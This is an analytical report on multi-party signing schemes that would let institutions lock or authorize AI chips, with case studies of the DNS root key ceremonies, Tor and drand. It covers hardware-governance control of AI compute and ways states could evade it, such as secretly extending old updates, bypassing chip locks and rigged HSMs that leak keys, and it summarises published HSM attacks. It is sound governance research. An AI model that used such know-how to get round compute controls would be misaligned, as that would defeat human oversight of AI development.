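Going from three-of-three to two-of-three makes an unwanted stop about 900 times less likely and a successful theft about 150 times more likely. On these numbers the change looks worthwhile, because three-of-three has a 14.5 percent chance of an accidental worldwide stop each year, or about one every six or seven years. Adding holders can reduce both risks. Going from two-of-three to three-of-five lowers the chance of a stop to 0.00005 percent and the chance of theft to 0.008 percent.

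The theft column covers only one year, though, and undetected thefts add up. After five years without new keys or refreshed shares, the chance that thieves hold two of the three keys is 2.6 percent, more than twenty times the one-year figure. Petrie suggests giving different batches of chips different keys, which would limit what a thief could unlock, as long as the holders didn't store all the keys together.

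Absences can also last much longer than a week. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) points out that engineers almost always report reliability for a system with every part working, but operators have to make decisions after some parts have failed. If one of three holders drops out for a year, a two-of-three scheme becomes two-of-two, and the chance of a stop during that year is about 10 percent. A scheme with a spare holder therefore still needs a quick way to replace a missing holder.

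Even experts can lose a key. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) divided the key for its 2025 election among three trustees and required all three to decrypt the result, so that no two could collude to read individual votes. One trustee then irretrievably lost their part, and IACR had to void the election, start a new one and adopt a two-of-three rule (IACR, 2025). IACR could ask its members to vote again, but the owners of locked chips would not have that option.

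### Shared causes of failure

Holders in different cities may still depend on the same things. If they all use one model of HSM, a faulty update could stop every device on the same day. If they all rent servers from one cloud provider, an outage or a break-in there could affect them all. If they are all in one country, its government could order them all to sign or stop signing.

If several key holders buy the same model of hardware security module, one bug in that model can affect them all. Nuclear engineers call this a common-cause failure. According to *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), it needs both a cause and a coupling factor, which is whatever exposes several components to that cause. Here, the bug is the cause, and the holders' decision to buy the same model is the coupling factor.

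Suppose each holder is as reliable as before, but 5 percent of its missed weeks, and 5 percent of the thefts, have a cause that affects all three holders at once. Under two-of-three, the yearly chance of a stop rises from 0.016 to 0.27 percent, nearly all of it from shared causes. Under three-of-three, the chance that thieves get all the keys rises from 0.0008 to 0.1 percent. The chance of a stop under three-of-three hardly changes, because any single failure already causes one.

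With larger groups, the independence assumption gives unrealistically low risks. If six of nine holders must sign, the table's method puts the yearly chance of a successful theft at about one in 200 million. A shared weakness that exposes every key once in a thousand years would be a far greater risk. The THORChain thief exploited a shared weakness: all the honest computers ran the same faulty library, so the thief needed only one computer to defeat a two-thirds rule.

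The 5 percent is a guess, and better data may not be available. Engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails but very little about how often several fail together, according to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013). A new kind of institution would have no record of failures.

Looking for shared dependencies is probably more useful than calculating odds. For each supplier, software library and government, the designers can ask how many holders it could disable and how many keys it could expose. If six of nine holders must sign, a government that controls four can stop the chips, and one that controls six can keep them running during a pause. If two of three must sign, no two holders should share an important dependency.

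Using different equipment reduces common-cause failures, but *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), a study of nuclear plant controls, warns that it never removes them completely. Different equipment can also make stoppages more likely. In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a security processor for the same chip. The chip would lock if the processors disagreed, so neither bloc could use a secret backdoor in its own processor, but a fault in either processor could stop the chip.

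### Unanimous approval, with an expiry date

Aarne and Petrie mainly discuss chips that enforce rules about AI development. Such a chip might block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model passed safety checks. The rules would arrive in signed firmware updates. Each update would expire, perhaps after three months, and a chip whose update had expired would lock. The signers, whom Aarne and Petrie call approvers, would therefore decide what the chips may do and whether they keep running.

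In the basic version, the approvers are a few major states or blocs, and all of them must sign each new update. This prevents some of them from writing rules against another, but it also lets the approver least worried about AI limit how strict the rules can be. A larger group would probably include someone even less worried, and would take longer to agree.

The main alternative is a supermajority, perhaps with more votes for some states than others. Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept it, because a coalition could slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one state uses, to punish that state or make it share its technology. Each major state would therefore bargain for enough votes to block a change. With nine votes and a threshold of six, blocking takes four votes. (Aarne and Petrie's formula, *n* − *k*, gives three, but the other six votes would then be enough to pass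 the change.) But some states might want the power to outvote a country that was becoming too strong, and might accept the risk of being outvoted if they couldn't tell who the target would be.

Requiring every approver to sign is dangerous when authorizations expire. If one refuses to sign the next update, every chip locks, so any approver can demand concessions for its signature. An approver that had secretly found a way around the lock on its own chips would have even more leverage, because its refusal would shut down only everyone else's chips.

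Aarne and Petrie propose making it easier to extend the current rules than to change them. Changing the rules would still require every approver, but a majority, or even a single approver, could extend the existing update. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) uses a similar asymmetry in a scheme where stakeholders vote on whether an AI agent gets a signed compute licence. The agent needs more net support to start than to continue, so small changes in opinion don't keep switching it on and off.

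Easy extensions make another kind of cheating possible. Suppose all the approvers sign a stricter update after learning of a new danger. One of them could also secretly extend the old update and keep using it in some of its data centres. Those chips would have no way of knowing that the stricter rules existed. Aarne and Petrie consider three remedies:

- Require more approvers for an extension. The cheat would then need accomplices, but hostage-taking becomes easier again. If two of three approvers must sign an extension, any two can refuse and make demands of the third.
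- Have chips prove remotely which update they are running, and prevent them from going back to an older one. A state could still claim that some chips had been lost in transit and run them in a secret data centre.
- Keep each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research. One difficulty is that a backup of the key in a second device would need to know what the first had signed.

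A chip could also fall back to a restricted baseline when its update expires, instead of locking completely. It might still do any computation in a small cluster with slow connections, or run models the approvers had already confirmed were safe. A failed negotiation would then stop frontier research but let many everyday uses continue, and extensions might be unnecessary. States might accept majority voting more readily if losing a vote didn't mean losing all their computing. But Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be very hard to build into early versions, and doubt a major state would accept an indefinite ban on frontier research.

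### Who should be able to stop the chips?

Under Buterin's rule, one refusal disables everything. Aarne and Petrie suggest almost the opposite for operating licences, which authorize individual chips. A signature from any one of several major states would be enough to keep a chip running, so disabling it would require all of them to refuse.

The strongest argument for Buterin's rule is that it makes a pause harder to end under pressure. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of three bodies has a one-in-ten chance of giving in and signing during a pause. The chance that the chips restart early is 0.1 percent if all three must sign, 2.8 percent if two are enough, and 27 percent if one is enough. The rule also lets a single body withhold its signature as soon as it sees a danger, whereas persuading every major power that the danger is real may take months. The disadvantages are that accidental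 stops are frequent, as the table shows, and that a single body could use its veto for blackmail.

Under the any-one rule, a chip keeps working as long as one major state is willing to sign for it, which protects countries and companies from being cut off. If each major state instead had a veto over per-chip licences, it could disable its rivals' chips while its own kept running. But under the any-one rule, a state might also sign for smuggled chips, which would make the scheme nearly useless for the export controls that Petrie had in mind in 2024. A worldwide pause would require every signing state to keep refusing to sign, and one stolen key could end it.

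A single veto is less dangerous with broadcast authorization than with per-chip licences. A body that withholds a broadcast authorization also stops the chips in its own country, which should discourage it from doing so for a petty reason, unless it has broken the locks on those chips. A state that withholds per-chip licences may lose nothing.

Some people want a veto because it gives weaker parties leverage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares multisignature control of large training runs to distributing a veto. Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement in which each bloc could disable much of the others' computing. They expect a bloc would rarely use that power, but a bloc that was falling behind could use the threat to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. They also suggest it could be reasonable to give every major power the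 ability to block AI development, since the consequences would affect everyone. Such a veto would be easier to accept if it covered research chips but not the chips that run critical services.

A compromise is to require signatures from a large fraction of the holders. In 2024 Petrie suggested having several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two thirds, sign each licence, and noted that the choice depends partly on which organisations are responsible for AI chips. With nine regulators and a two-thirds requirement, six would have to sign. Licensing could continue with three absent, and it would take four to impose a pause by withholding their signatures. Any two groups of six share at least three members, so two conflicting authorizations could both be valid only if at least three regulators cheated by signing both.

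The chips could also apply different rules to different kinds of authorization. Petrie and Aarne envisage updates that need different approvers depending on their type. In Buterin's scheme, for instance, the chips might require all three bodies to sign the normal weekly authorization but let any two sign a one-week extension, at most twice in a row. A body with a broken machine would then have two weeks to repair it, and a body that kept refusing to sign would still stop the chips in the third week. But an urgent pause could start up to two weeks late, and the chips would need a secure way to count extensions.

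### Quorums at two levels

A quorum inside each institution can prevent many accidental stops while keeping the institution's veto. Suppose all three of Buterin's bodies must sign, but any two of a body's three offices can produce its signature. If each office is as reliable as a holder in the table, the yearly chance of an unwanted stop falls from 14.5 percent to 0.047 percent. The head of any body can still stop the chips by telling its offices not to sign.

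The real improvement would be smaller, because offices of one institution share management and probably software. A quorum of offices protects well against a fire or a lost key, but only the other institutions can protect against a corrupt director whom all the offices obey.

Two levels also give a different result from one large group. Under a simple six-of-nine rule for the same offices, two institutions could supply all six signatures without the third. With two levels, the chips still need six signatures, but two must come from each institution. Whether the chips keep running then depends on which offices are missing as well as how many, a distinction that Lagos and Ávila make for systems in general. If two offices are unavailable, the chips stop only if both belong to the same institution, as they do in nine of the 36 possible pairs.

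Countries can also be members of a quorum. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could form a bloc that acts as one approver alongside the major powers. The bloc could decide by supermajority, so that it could stop the world's chips but no single small state could.

If an institution uses threshold signatures, its partners can't tell from a signature whether the required number of holders took part. The institution could promise that two of its three holders must sign, then drop the rule without telling anyone. To know that the rule was still in force, its partners would have to send inspectors or witness how the institution creates and uses its key shares.

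## Storing and using a key in hardware security modules

Partners can witness how an institution uses its key only if the key stays where they can watch it. Organisations with valuable keys usually keep them in tamper-resistant hardware security modules (HSMs), because an intruder could copy a key from an ordinary computer without leaving a trace.

### What an HSM does

An HSM generates its own keys. A circuit inside it measures electrical noise, software turns the measurements into random numbers, and one of these becomes the private key. The HSM gives out only the public key. To get a signature, the operator's computer sends in a message, or a short number computed from it, and the HSM returns the signature. The HSM needs good random numbers for as long as the key is in use, because each ECDSA signature uses a new secret number *t*, and anyone who can predict *t* can calculate the private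 key.

The HSM signs only after officers activate it, usually with smart cards and a PIN. It can require several officers, for instance three of seven. A threshold signature scheme such as FROST also requires several participants, but it protects the key better because nobody ever assembles it. The HSM contains the whole key and the cards only unlock the device, so a thief who extracted the key could sign without any cards.

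The better models of hardware security module (HSM) have sensors that detect drilling, an opened cover or an abnormal voltage, and they erase their keys in response. An attempted theft can therefore destroy the keys, so the operator needs a backup. The HSM encrypts the private key with a second key before exporting a copy, and the operator can divide that second key among several people by secret sharing. To retire the private key, the operator has to erase it from every HSM and destroy every backup.

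### What certification tests

Buyers can't check most of this themselves, so they rely on certificates. The usual standard is FIPS 140, which the United States and Canada use for government purchases. Its current version, FIPS 140-3, has four levels.

| Level | Main physical protection | How operators identify themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts | No requirement |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering | By role |
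| 3 | A hard case or coating, and circuits that erase the keys if someone opens a cover | As individuals |
| 4 | Circuits that detect penetration from any side, and defences against deliberately induced faults | As individuals, with more than one proof of identity |

The manufacturer pays an accredited laboratory to test one version of the hardware and firmware. The laboratory sends its report to a joint US and Canadian programme. According to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, the report then waits until the laboratory has paid a fee and reviewers are available.

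The laboratory checks that the device runs approved algorithms correctly, tests itself, identifies its operators and resists tampering as its security level requires. It does not check how a customer guards the smart cards or decides what to sign. It also cannot prove that the firmware has no undiscovered bugs or that the manufacturer has not hidden a weakness. In FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, NIST cautions that conformance is not enough to make a module secure. An operator who installs an urgent security fix may be running firmware that no laboratory has tested.

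Certificates also expire. Under NIST's timetable, FIPS 140-2 certificates counted for new systems through 21 September 2026, after which the remaining ones moved to a historical list. The devices themselves did not change, and the validation programme still supports their use in existing systems, according to ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024), a plan from the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. But an institution setting up its first HSMs now would want models with FIPS 140-3 certificates, which leaves it fewer to choose from.

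### The internet's DNS root key

ICANN's plan concerned the best-documented key of this kind, the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS). DNS translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use, and signatures on its records prevent a forger from sending people to the wrong address. To verify a signature, a computer checks each key against the one above it until it reaches the root key, whose public half it already has. IANA, which ICANN runs through an affiliate, controls the private half.

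The root key signs only a short list of other keys, one of which the company Verisign uses for the daily signing. The root key is therefore needed only at four key ceremonies a year, which are scripted and witnessed sessions. IANA holds the ceremonies at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each site has HSMs that contain a copy of the key and never connect to a network.

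The roles below come from ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), a manual that IANA has since revised.

| Role | People | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | At least two per site | The running of the ceremony, and a second key to every deposit box |
| Internal witness | At least two per site | Entry to the inner rooms, together with the administrator |
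| Safe controller | Four per site | The combinations of two safes, each known to two of the four |
| Crypto officer | Seven per site | The key to a deposit box with smart cards in it |
| Recovery key share holder | Seven in all | One share each of the key that encrypts the backups |

The crypto officers and share holders come from the internet's technical community and have no affiliation with ICANN or Verisign. The others are mostly staff.

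### An ordinary ceremony

A month or two beforehand, Verisign prepares a file of the public keys that need signatures for the next quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). IANA's staff compute a short fingerprint of the file and confirm it with Verisign by telephone or another separate channel. The ceremony then goes as follows:

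1. Staff escort the officers and outside witnesses to the ceremony room. Nobody may enter this room, or stay in it, alone.
2. The administrator and an internal witness open the safe room, a cage that people can reach only through the ceremony room. One safe controller opens the safe with the HSMs, and another opens the safe with the deposit boxes.
3. Three crypto officers each open a box, using their own key and the administrator's. They take out smart cards in numbered, tamper-evident bags, and the participants check the numbers and look for damage.
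4. The administrator starts a computer that has no network connection. It runs an operating system that IANA publishes, so outsiders can examine it.
5. Three officers' cards, inserted one at a time, activate the HSM.
6. The administrator loads Verisign's file from a portable drive. The computer checks that it follows from the previous quarter's file, or a Verisign representative reads the fingerprint aloud. The HSM signs, and the computer checks the signatures.
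7. Staff switch off the HSM, seal the equipment and cards in tamper-evident bags, and lock them away.

IANA streams each ceremony live. *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) also provides the annotated script, footage from three cameras, and the logs of the computer and the HSM for the ceremony on 12 August 2026, which IANA scheduled for four hours. The HSM signed four versions of the quarter's keys that day, one for going ahead with a planned change of root key and three for delaying it or backing out.

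One community representative wrote in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) that participants review every ceremony for possible improvements. After one review, they added a plastic shield to hide the contacts of a memory card. A faulty safe lock once delayed a ceremony by two days.

An accounting firm independent of ICANN audits the arrangements each year. IANA (2026) reported a sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions, for the period to 30 November 2025. Auditors do sometimes find problems at ICANN, as when ICANN (2024) reported four exceptions in an audit of a different system. But an audit of procedures can't show whether the HSM itself has a hidden flaw.

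### How well these arrangements protect the key

Using the root key takes at least seven people: an administrator, an internal witness, two safe controllers and three crypto officers. ICANN calculates that if 5 percent of such people were dishonest, the chance that they could form a group able to misuse the key would be less than one in a million. With the minimum staff in the table, the chance of finding enough dishonest people at one site is about one in three million. If four administrators and four internal witnesses could serve there, it would rise to about one in 800,000. Extra staff make it easier to hold a ceremony on time but also give a conspirator more people to recruit.

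These odds, like the earlier ones for key holders, assume that people act independently. A director who ordered several employees to cooperate could make a conspiracy much more likely.

Some of the barriers are also weaker than they look. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every smart card, and anyone can read the policy online. If an officer's deposit-box key is unavailable, the 2022 manual lets staff force the box open at a witnessed ceremony. A group of corrupt staff could therefore get the cards without any officer. This would be hard to hide, because it would leave broken locks and torn bags, and the video and logs might also show it.

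Detecting a stolen key is more useful for the DNS than it would be for AI chips. If IANA finds that someone has stolen the root key, it aims to publish an interim replacement within 48 hours. A chip with the public key fixed in its silicon cannot accept a replacement, so the institution holding the private key would need stronger barriers against theft by its own staff.

The backups have a separate quorum. IANA keeps encrypted copies of the private key at both sites, and five of the seven recovery key share holders must combine their shares to reconstruct the key that encrypts those copies. The holders keep their shares in bank deposit boxes or similar places in different parts of the world, and each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share. They don't attend ordinary ceremonies, but IANA would need them if it lost its working HSMs and had to rebuild from backups.

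### When the manufacturer stopped making the HSM

In April 2023, shortly before it was due to create its next root key, IANA learned that the manufacturer of its HSMs was leaving the business. IANA had chosen the model, the Keyper, because no other suitable HSM had a FIPS 140-2 Level 4 certificate. The Keyper would have no successor and could not transfer a private key to another manufacturer's device, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023).

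IANA created the key anyway, to keep its options open, and bought spare Keypers. IANA's *Update on Hardware Security Modules and Rollover Plans for the Root Zone KSK* explains that it held off publishing the new public key because it expected to abandon the key. It did so, and in 2024 it created another key on HSMs from the French company Thales. *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026) gives 11 October 2026 as the planned date of that key's first use, three and a half years after IANA received the manufacturer's announcement.

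IANA is destroying its old HSMs gradually. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026), it destroyed two from the Virginia site after the April 2026 ceremony. It destroyed two from the California site in August. The HSM that signed in August was also an old one, since IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 48* (2023) shows it in use in February 2023. Under the 2024 plan, IANA would destroy the last Keypers in 2027, along with the 2023 key. IANA therefore has to guard that key for about four years, even though it never used it.

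The new HSMs also required changes to the security arrangements. The Thales model was a candidate for a Level 3 certificate, not Level 4, and was still under review when ICANN chose it. ICANN argued that the main advantage of Level 4 was tamper detection that works even when the device is off. That feature needs a battery, which can fail, and IANA would respond to a break-in the same way with or without it. The argument is reasonable for devices that spend nearly all their time in a guarded safe, but IANA also had little choice. The smart cards for the two sites also became identical. The deposit boxes still tie each officer to one site, but a stolen set of cards could work at both.

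Verisign also had to switch, because it used the same Keyper model for the key that signs the root zone every day. *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* (Wessels, 2025) announced that Verisign would move to Thales too, and would keep the previous key published for 80 days instead of 10 in case it had to go back. One company's decision had disrupted two key holders, and both now depend on another single company, Thales.

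The discontinuation of an HSM model would be more dangerous for locked AI chips than it was for IANA. IANA could drop its 2023 key because no computer relied on it yet, and it published the 2024 key 21 months before that key's planned first use. If a chip's public key is in its silicon and the private key cannot leave a discontinued HSM, the chip will stop working for good some time after the last spare HSM fails.

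A key holder could stockpile HSMs, as IANA did, but their batteries and other parts age in storage. The key holder could instead choose a model that can pass an encrypted key to another manufacturer's device, but a thief might find a way to use that feature. Holders of a threshold key could reshare it into new devices. However, FROST needs partial signatures and standard HSM commands make only complete ones, so each HSM would have to run custom software. In 2024, the Thales model could make Ed25519 signatures, the type FROST can produce, only outside its certified mode.

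The simplest protection is probably to give each chip several public keys from the start and keep the matching private keys in different makes of HSM. If any two of three signatures were enough to authorize a chip, the institution could keep authorizing chips after one HSM product line was discontinued.

### Flaws that researchers have found

Certified devices have had serious flaws. *Everybody Be Cool, This Is a Robbery!* (2019), by Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana of the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger, describes how they took full control of an HSM without any credentials, extracted all its keys and installed altered firmware that survived an update. The manufacturer, whose HSMs were used by major banks and cloud providers, released fixes. The attack works only while the attacker can send commands to the HSM, so keeping the HSM offline in a safe would have blocked it most of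 the time.

Guarding the room that holds an HSM doesn't protect the keys if the HSM generates weak ones. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), Matus Nemec and colleagues showed that software in security chips from the German company Infineon generated RSA keys with a recognizable structure, which let anyone with enough computing power work out many of the private keys from the public keys alone. Some of the affected products had FIPS 140-2 certificates.

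Thomas Roche, of the French security lab NinjaLab, found another flaw in Infineon chips and described it in *EUCLEAK* (2024). Each ECDSA signature requires the chip to divide by a secret random number, *t*, and the time this took varied slightly with *t*. Roche could recover the private key by measuring the chip's radio emissions at close range. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certifications under another demanding scheme, Common Criteria. The affected products included a small HSM from Yubico.

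### An HSM signs what its users tell it to sign

Even a flawless HSM usually receives only a hash of the message, a short number computed from it, so it can't check what the signature authorizes or for which week. If an intruder had altered the file on the signing computer, honest officers could activate the HSM and unknowingly sign the intruder's version.

The root key's operator deals with this outside the HSM. ICANN's rules allow the key to sign only one type of record. Each signature can last at most 21 days and must normally expire within 180 days of the ceremony. People and software enforce these limits, and executives can approve an exception to the 180-day limit in an emergency.

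A key holder for AI chips could move some of the checking into the HSM. Custom software could read the whole authorization and sign it only if its week number was one higher than the last, much like the numbering device that Aarne and Petrie suggest for approvers. This would prevent an intruder from getting an authorization signed for a distant week. But an intruder could still request the next one, and the HSM has no record of a pause unless somebody enters one.

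### Could rival states trust each other's HSMs?

How far one state must trust another's HSM depends on how many bodies must sign. Under Buterin's three-of-three rule, a body with a sound HSM can prevent a wrongful authorization even if the other two bodies' HSMs leak their keys, but it could not do so if any one body's signature were enough.

If one international institution held the only key, rival states would all have to trust the device that stored it. They have good reason to be suspicious. In *The intelligence coup of the century* (2020), Greg Miller of the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to governments around the world for decades.

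A rigged HSM could pass every ordinary test. Its supposedly random private key could come from a formula that its manufacturer knows. It could also leak a good key through its signatures, by choosing each *t* in a way that only the manufacturer could predict. The key holder would itself publish those signatures every week, so the HSM would not need a hidden radio. The cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung described attacks of this kind in the 1990s.

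States could prevent the first trick by creating the key together, with each contributing random numbers from its own equipment. They could prevent the second by using a signature type such as ordinary Ed25519, in which *t* follows from the key and the message by a fixed rule. Two HSMs that follow this rule and hold the same key will produce identical signatures for the same message. Each state could build one, and the institution could publish a signature only if the two matched. IANA already had two HSMs sign the same quarter's keys in February 2023, though presumably both were Keypers. The drawbacks are that the key must be able to move between two makes of HSM, and that either state's HSM could leak it another way. FROST can't use this check because its holders need fresh random secrets.

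Open hardware would let every state study the same design. NLnet Labs' *Supporting DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* mentions an existing open-source HSM called CrypTech. Publishing a design doesn't prove that a particular device follows it, so the states would also need to inspect the devices. They could order 20, let a rival choose ten to take apart, and use only the others. If five of the 20 were rigged, the rival would have a 98 percent chance of opening at least one rigged device, but if only one was rigged, the chance would be 50 percent. The inspectors would also have to recognise a small change in a very complicated chip.

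Shared certification could help. FIPS 140-3 relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, so Chinese and American laboratories could test the same HSM against the same requirements. Each side would still worry about flaws the other had found and kept secret. It would probably be easier for each state to keep its own key in an HSM it had built, and for the chips to require signatures from both keys.

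## Signing on schedule

Even if an institution guards its HSMs carefully, the chips will stop unless it signs a new authorization before the current one expires. How hard it is to meet every deadline depends first on how many signatures the scheme needs.

### From 52 signatures a year to two billion a day

Under a weekly broadcast scheme, each key holder signs 52 times a year. A few officers can do that by hand, with an HSM that never connects to a network. Petrie's 2025 example, by contrast, involves two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second, which only connected machines that sign automatically could produce. They would have to sign at any hour, because a restarted chip can do nothing until its new licences arrive.

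The key holder could make fewer signatures by signing licences in batches. Software would compute a short fingerprint of each licence and keep combining the fingerprints in pairs until only one was left, which the HSM would sign. A single signature could cover two billion licences. Each block would receive the signature and the 31 other fingerprints it needs to compute the final one from its own licence, about a kilobyte in all. But if officers signed one batch a day, a chip that restarted just after the session would sit idle until the next day. The officers would also be approving the final fingerprint without having read the two billion licences it covers.

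Petrie's 2024 design is easier to run with an offline key. Each licence is issued for a specific chip rather than in response to a random nonce, so the key holder can prepare it in advance. The sample licence lasts just under six days, so a million chips would need about two licences a second on average. If an HSM could make 1,000 signatures a second, officers could sign one licence for every chip in about 17 minutes.

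A key holder could also divide the work between two keys, as ICANN and Verisign do for the DNS. Officers could use an offline authorization key to certify a connected signing key once a week, so that a thief could use the connected key only until its certificate expired. The chips would need a way to check the date, but Petrie's security blocks count operations and have no clock.

### Getting enough officers into the room

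Suppose an HSM needs three of seven officers, as ICANN's do for the root key, and each officer can attend 90 percent of sessions, independently of the others. A session fails if nobody, only one officer or only two can come. The chance of that is

0.1⁷ + 7 × 0.9 × 0.1⁶ + 21 × 0.9² × 0.1⁵

or about 0.018 percent. With weekly sessions, at least one would fail in about 0.9 percent of years. The risk rises steeply if the officers are less reliable.

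| Each officer's availability | Sessions that fail | Years with a failure, signing weekly | Years with a failure, signing quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.018% | 0.9% | 0.07% |
| 80% | 0.47% | 22% | 1.9% |
| 70% | 2.9% | 78% | 11% |
| 50% | 23% | Almost 100% | 64% |

Absences among the other people in the room may be a bigger problem than absences among the officers. ICANN's minimum staffing provides only two people for each of four other roles. If each of these people is also available 90 percent of the time, at least one role will be unfilled in 3.9 percent of sessions, or about twice a year if sessions are weekly. Training four people for each role would cut the share of sessions affected to 0.04 percent.

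An institution can still sign on time after a failed session if it leaves time to try again. IANA keeps the day after each ceremony free as a backup date. A key holder that met on Monday to sign the authorization for the following Monday would have a week to try again. But a second attempt helps little if officers are absent for months, and a single event can keep most of them away at once.

### How the DNS root got through 2020

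On 11 February 2020, the day before a root key ceremony in California, IANA was replacing the locks on its two safes because the manufacturer had discontinued the old model. One of the old locks failed and would not open. IANA's head, Davies, postponed the ceremony for the first time in ten years and considered moving it to the duplicate site in Virginia (*Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, 2020).

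A locksmith expected to drill the safe open in a few hours but needed two days. IANA could still use the California site only because three officers changed their travel plans and stayed, as one of them recounted in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020). The ceremony began on Saturday evening, three days late, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020). The delay did no harm, because nobody needed the new signatures until April. The same delay would have stopped the world's chips if a key holder had been signing each weekly authorization on the day it was due.

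The next ceremony was due in Virginia on 23 April, when governments had restricted travel because of COVID-19. Some officers withdrew for personal reasons, others because of restrictions by their government or employer, and others could not get flights. By 31 March IANA no longer had high confidence of a normal quorum, Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, told network operators. ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) set out four options, in order of preference:

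- Hold the ceremony as planned, with at least three officers.
- Find a date when all three of the Virginia officers who lived in the United States could come. If one of them fell ill, the ceremony would fail.
- If neither looked certain by 8 May, hold a ceremony in California with a minimum of local staff and no officers in the room.
- If that had not happened by 19 June, stop signing the root, and ask network operators around the world to switch off their signature checks before the existing signatures ran out in July.

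ICANN expected the last option would probably cause widespread outages, and chose the ceremony with local staff. Four officers posted their keys in tamper-evident bags to four different IANA employees and watched the ceremony online (Murphy, 2020, *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*). Seven people were on site, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*.

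At Root KSK Ceremony 41, IANA signed keys for three quarters instead of one. The logs in *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (IANA, 2020) show that the three signing runs began within 13 minutes of one another, so the six extra months of signatures took hardly any extra time. ICANN kept the later sets and gave them to Verisign on the usual schedule. It handed over the last set on 16 November, according to *SKR 2021-Q1 Transmitted to Verisign* (Pavez, 2020). Pavez announced that IANA again planned for seven local staff and three quarters of signatures at the next ceremony, in February 2021.

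ICANN met every deadline, but it did so by giving up much of the protection the officers were there to provide. When IANA first described the plan, Myasoedov (2020) replied that using officers' credentials in their absence would "shatter confidence" in the whole arrangement. For one day, ICANN's staff and people taking instructions from ICANN could use the root key without anyone else. Live video and outside auditors made secret misuse difficult, but people would be more tempted to misuse an authorization key. An institution that can suspend its quorum in an emergency also has a motive to declare emergencies.

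It is better for a full quorum to sign a reserve authorization in advance. If ICANN had signed three quarters' keys in February, while three officers were in the room, it could have postponed the April ceremony for months. With such a reserve, a key holder for AI chips could do without an emergency procedure, or at least one that bypasses its officers. It would not need one during a pause, because it would have nothing urgent to sign.

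### Tor's hourly signatures

Tor is a network of about 9,400 relays, mostly run by volunteers, that hides where internet traffic comes from. Its software needs an up-to-date list of the relays, called the consensus. Every hour, directory authorities, a small group of computers run by different people, vote on the list and sign it with separate keys. More than half must sign. Tor Project's *Consensus Health* showed eight authorities in November 2026, so at least five had to sign each hour.

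The Tor Project's specification staggers the lists so that at least three are valid at any time, which gives the authorities a few hours to recover from a failure. Ordinary Tor software allows more time, because it will use a list up to 24 hours old.

On 10 January 2021, Tor's overloaded authorities failed to produce a consensus for several hours in a row, and the last one expired. Most users noticed nothing, because most of Tor's software allowed a grace period after expiry. But onion services, which are websites reachable only through Tor, stopped working for a few hours because their software didn't apply the grace period. Tor Project's *v3 onion services unusable for a few hours today* proposed giving them the same leeway as the rest of Tor. If an AI chip's circuits had the same flaw, a software update could not fix it.

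A worse overload began on 27 January, and this one looked deliberate. Tor's co-founder, Dingledine, had a temporary fix running on one authority that evening. Most of the other operators were asleep, and he decided to let them sleep and install the fix in the morning (Dingledine, *New attack on the dir auths (Jan 27)*, 2021). The whole disruption lasted 30 and a half hours, according to Tor Project's *Disruption of v3 onion services and consensus building* (2021). Waiting until morning was reasonable with a 24-hour allowance, but a scheme with an hourly deadline and no allowance would need operators awake in several time zones.

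A majority of signatures can also be too few. In March 2016 the authorities, then nine, split over the list, and only five signed the version that won, which was just enough. But one of the five had recently changed its key, and software that didn't yet include the new key counted only four valid signatures and rejected the list (Tor Project's *Invalid consensus today* explains the error). The authorities agreed again soon afterwards and the problem disappeared. Chips from different production runs could differ in the same way over which signatures they accept as valid.

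Each authority also has a long-term key, which its operator keeps offline and uses to certify an online signing key for three to 12 months at a time. In November 2026, the eight online keys had expiry dates ranging from 8 December 2026 to 21 September 2027. If an operator forgot to renew, the network would therefore lose one signature rather than all eight on the same day.

### drand's signature every three seconds

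The drand network publishes random numbers that anyone can use, for instance to run a lottery nobody can rig. Its operators, a coalition called the League of Entropy, hold shares of one key. At fixed intervals their computers jointly sign the current round number, and the random number comes from that signature. The network uses BLS signatures, which take one message from each holder instead of the two rounds FROST needs.

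In 2023, any 12 of drand's 22 computers could together produce a signature. drand (2023) reported that one of its networks had signed every 30 seconds for three years without missing a round, or more than three million signatures in a row. A newer network on the same computers signs every three seconds. League of Entropy's *DRAND network status* reported 100 percent uptime for the 90 days to 28 February 2026. So independent organisations can sign together very reliably, even at a pace much faster than broadcast authorizations would need.

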